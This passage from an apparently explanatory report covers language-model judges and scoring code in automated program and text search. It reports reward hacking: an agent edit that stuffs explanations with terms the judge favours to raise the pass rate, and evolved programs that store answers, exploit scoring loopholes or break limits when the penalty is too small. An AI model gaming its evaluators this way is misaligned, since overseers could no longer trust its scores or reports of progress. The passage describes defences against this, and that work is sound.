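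Wahi lists three kinds of failure as unsolved, including judges that rank a trivial fault above a serious one and judges that reject correct reasoning because of its wording. Leniency is only partly addressed, and nobody has measured whether the proposed remedy works. A more basic problem is that the pass rate often comes from a judge too. The edit that filled an agent's explanations with terms the judge scores highly raised the pass rate, so rerunning the cases would have appeared to confirm that the edit was an improvement.

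Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives AlphaEvolve users similar advice for evolved programs. It recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file hidden from the language model and validating winners on held-out data after the experiment. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input, to catch answers that depend on chance, and distrusting any program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer. Hiding the code makes loopholes harder to find, but a search can still find them by trial and error because the scores guide it.

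Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* tells users to calculate scores in code rather than have a language model do it. It favors partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8, much as in MADE's lists of yes-or-no requirements. Partial credit guides the search, but it can also reward breaking a rule. If a program gains 50 points by ignoring a limit and loses 30 as a penalty, the search will keep it. Google recommends a much larger penalty to prevent this. Neither page reports how often these measures succeed.

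### Costs and suitable tasks

| Approach | Evidence needed | Main cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a judge once and freeze it | Hundreds of past results | Collecting the results | New tasks with the same scoring rule |
| Measure selected candidates | Tens or hundreds of new measurements | The measurements | Slow tests with a clear result |
| Replace the judge at checkpoints | A fixed set of labelled examples | Re-scoring old candidates | Long searches whose candidates change a lot |
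| Let code overrule the judge | Known facts or rules | Writing the checks | Tasks with some requirements that code can test |

The resources needed for evaluation vary enormously. Each JET search made 20,500 shopping trips, and Teng and colleagues didn't analyze the cost. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per measurement as the ordinary search. The extra tokens are worthwhile if they save a four-day battery test, but not if the exact test takes a second. With a weaker language model, Janus finished ahead of the ordinary search on the battery task, but its progress averaged over the budget was lower.

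Mechanical checks are cheap and can save money by rejecting bad edits before the tests run. In one round on Wahi's largest set of tests, diagnosing, drafting and approving an edit took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million.

Tests that need many evaluations can also wait until the end of the search. After a search with sparse scoring, Luo and colleagues tested the candidates on more and more questions, dropping the weaker ones at each stage. This took about half as many evaluations as testing every candidate in full, and the final programs did slightly better on average. Skipping the final stage lowered the programs' average score by 1.7 points out of 100.

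An essay or a story has few facts for code to check and no sales figures, so readers' ratings would have to serve as the known rewards. The bottle shop could instead fit its judge to past sales across the catalogue, use code to reject false claims, and use its visitors only to compare the original description with the winner. Detecting an improvement from 30 to 40 buyers per thousand takes about 5,300 visitors per text, so a sales test can confirm a large gain even when it is far too slow to guide each step of the search.
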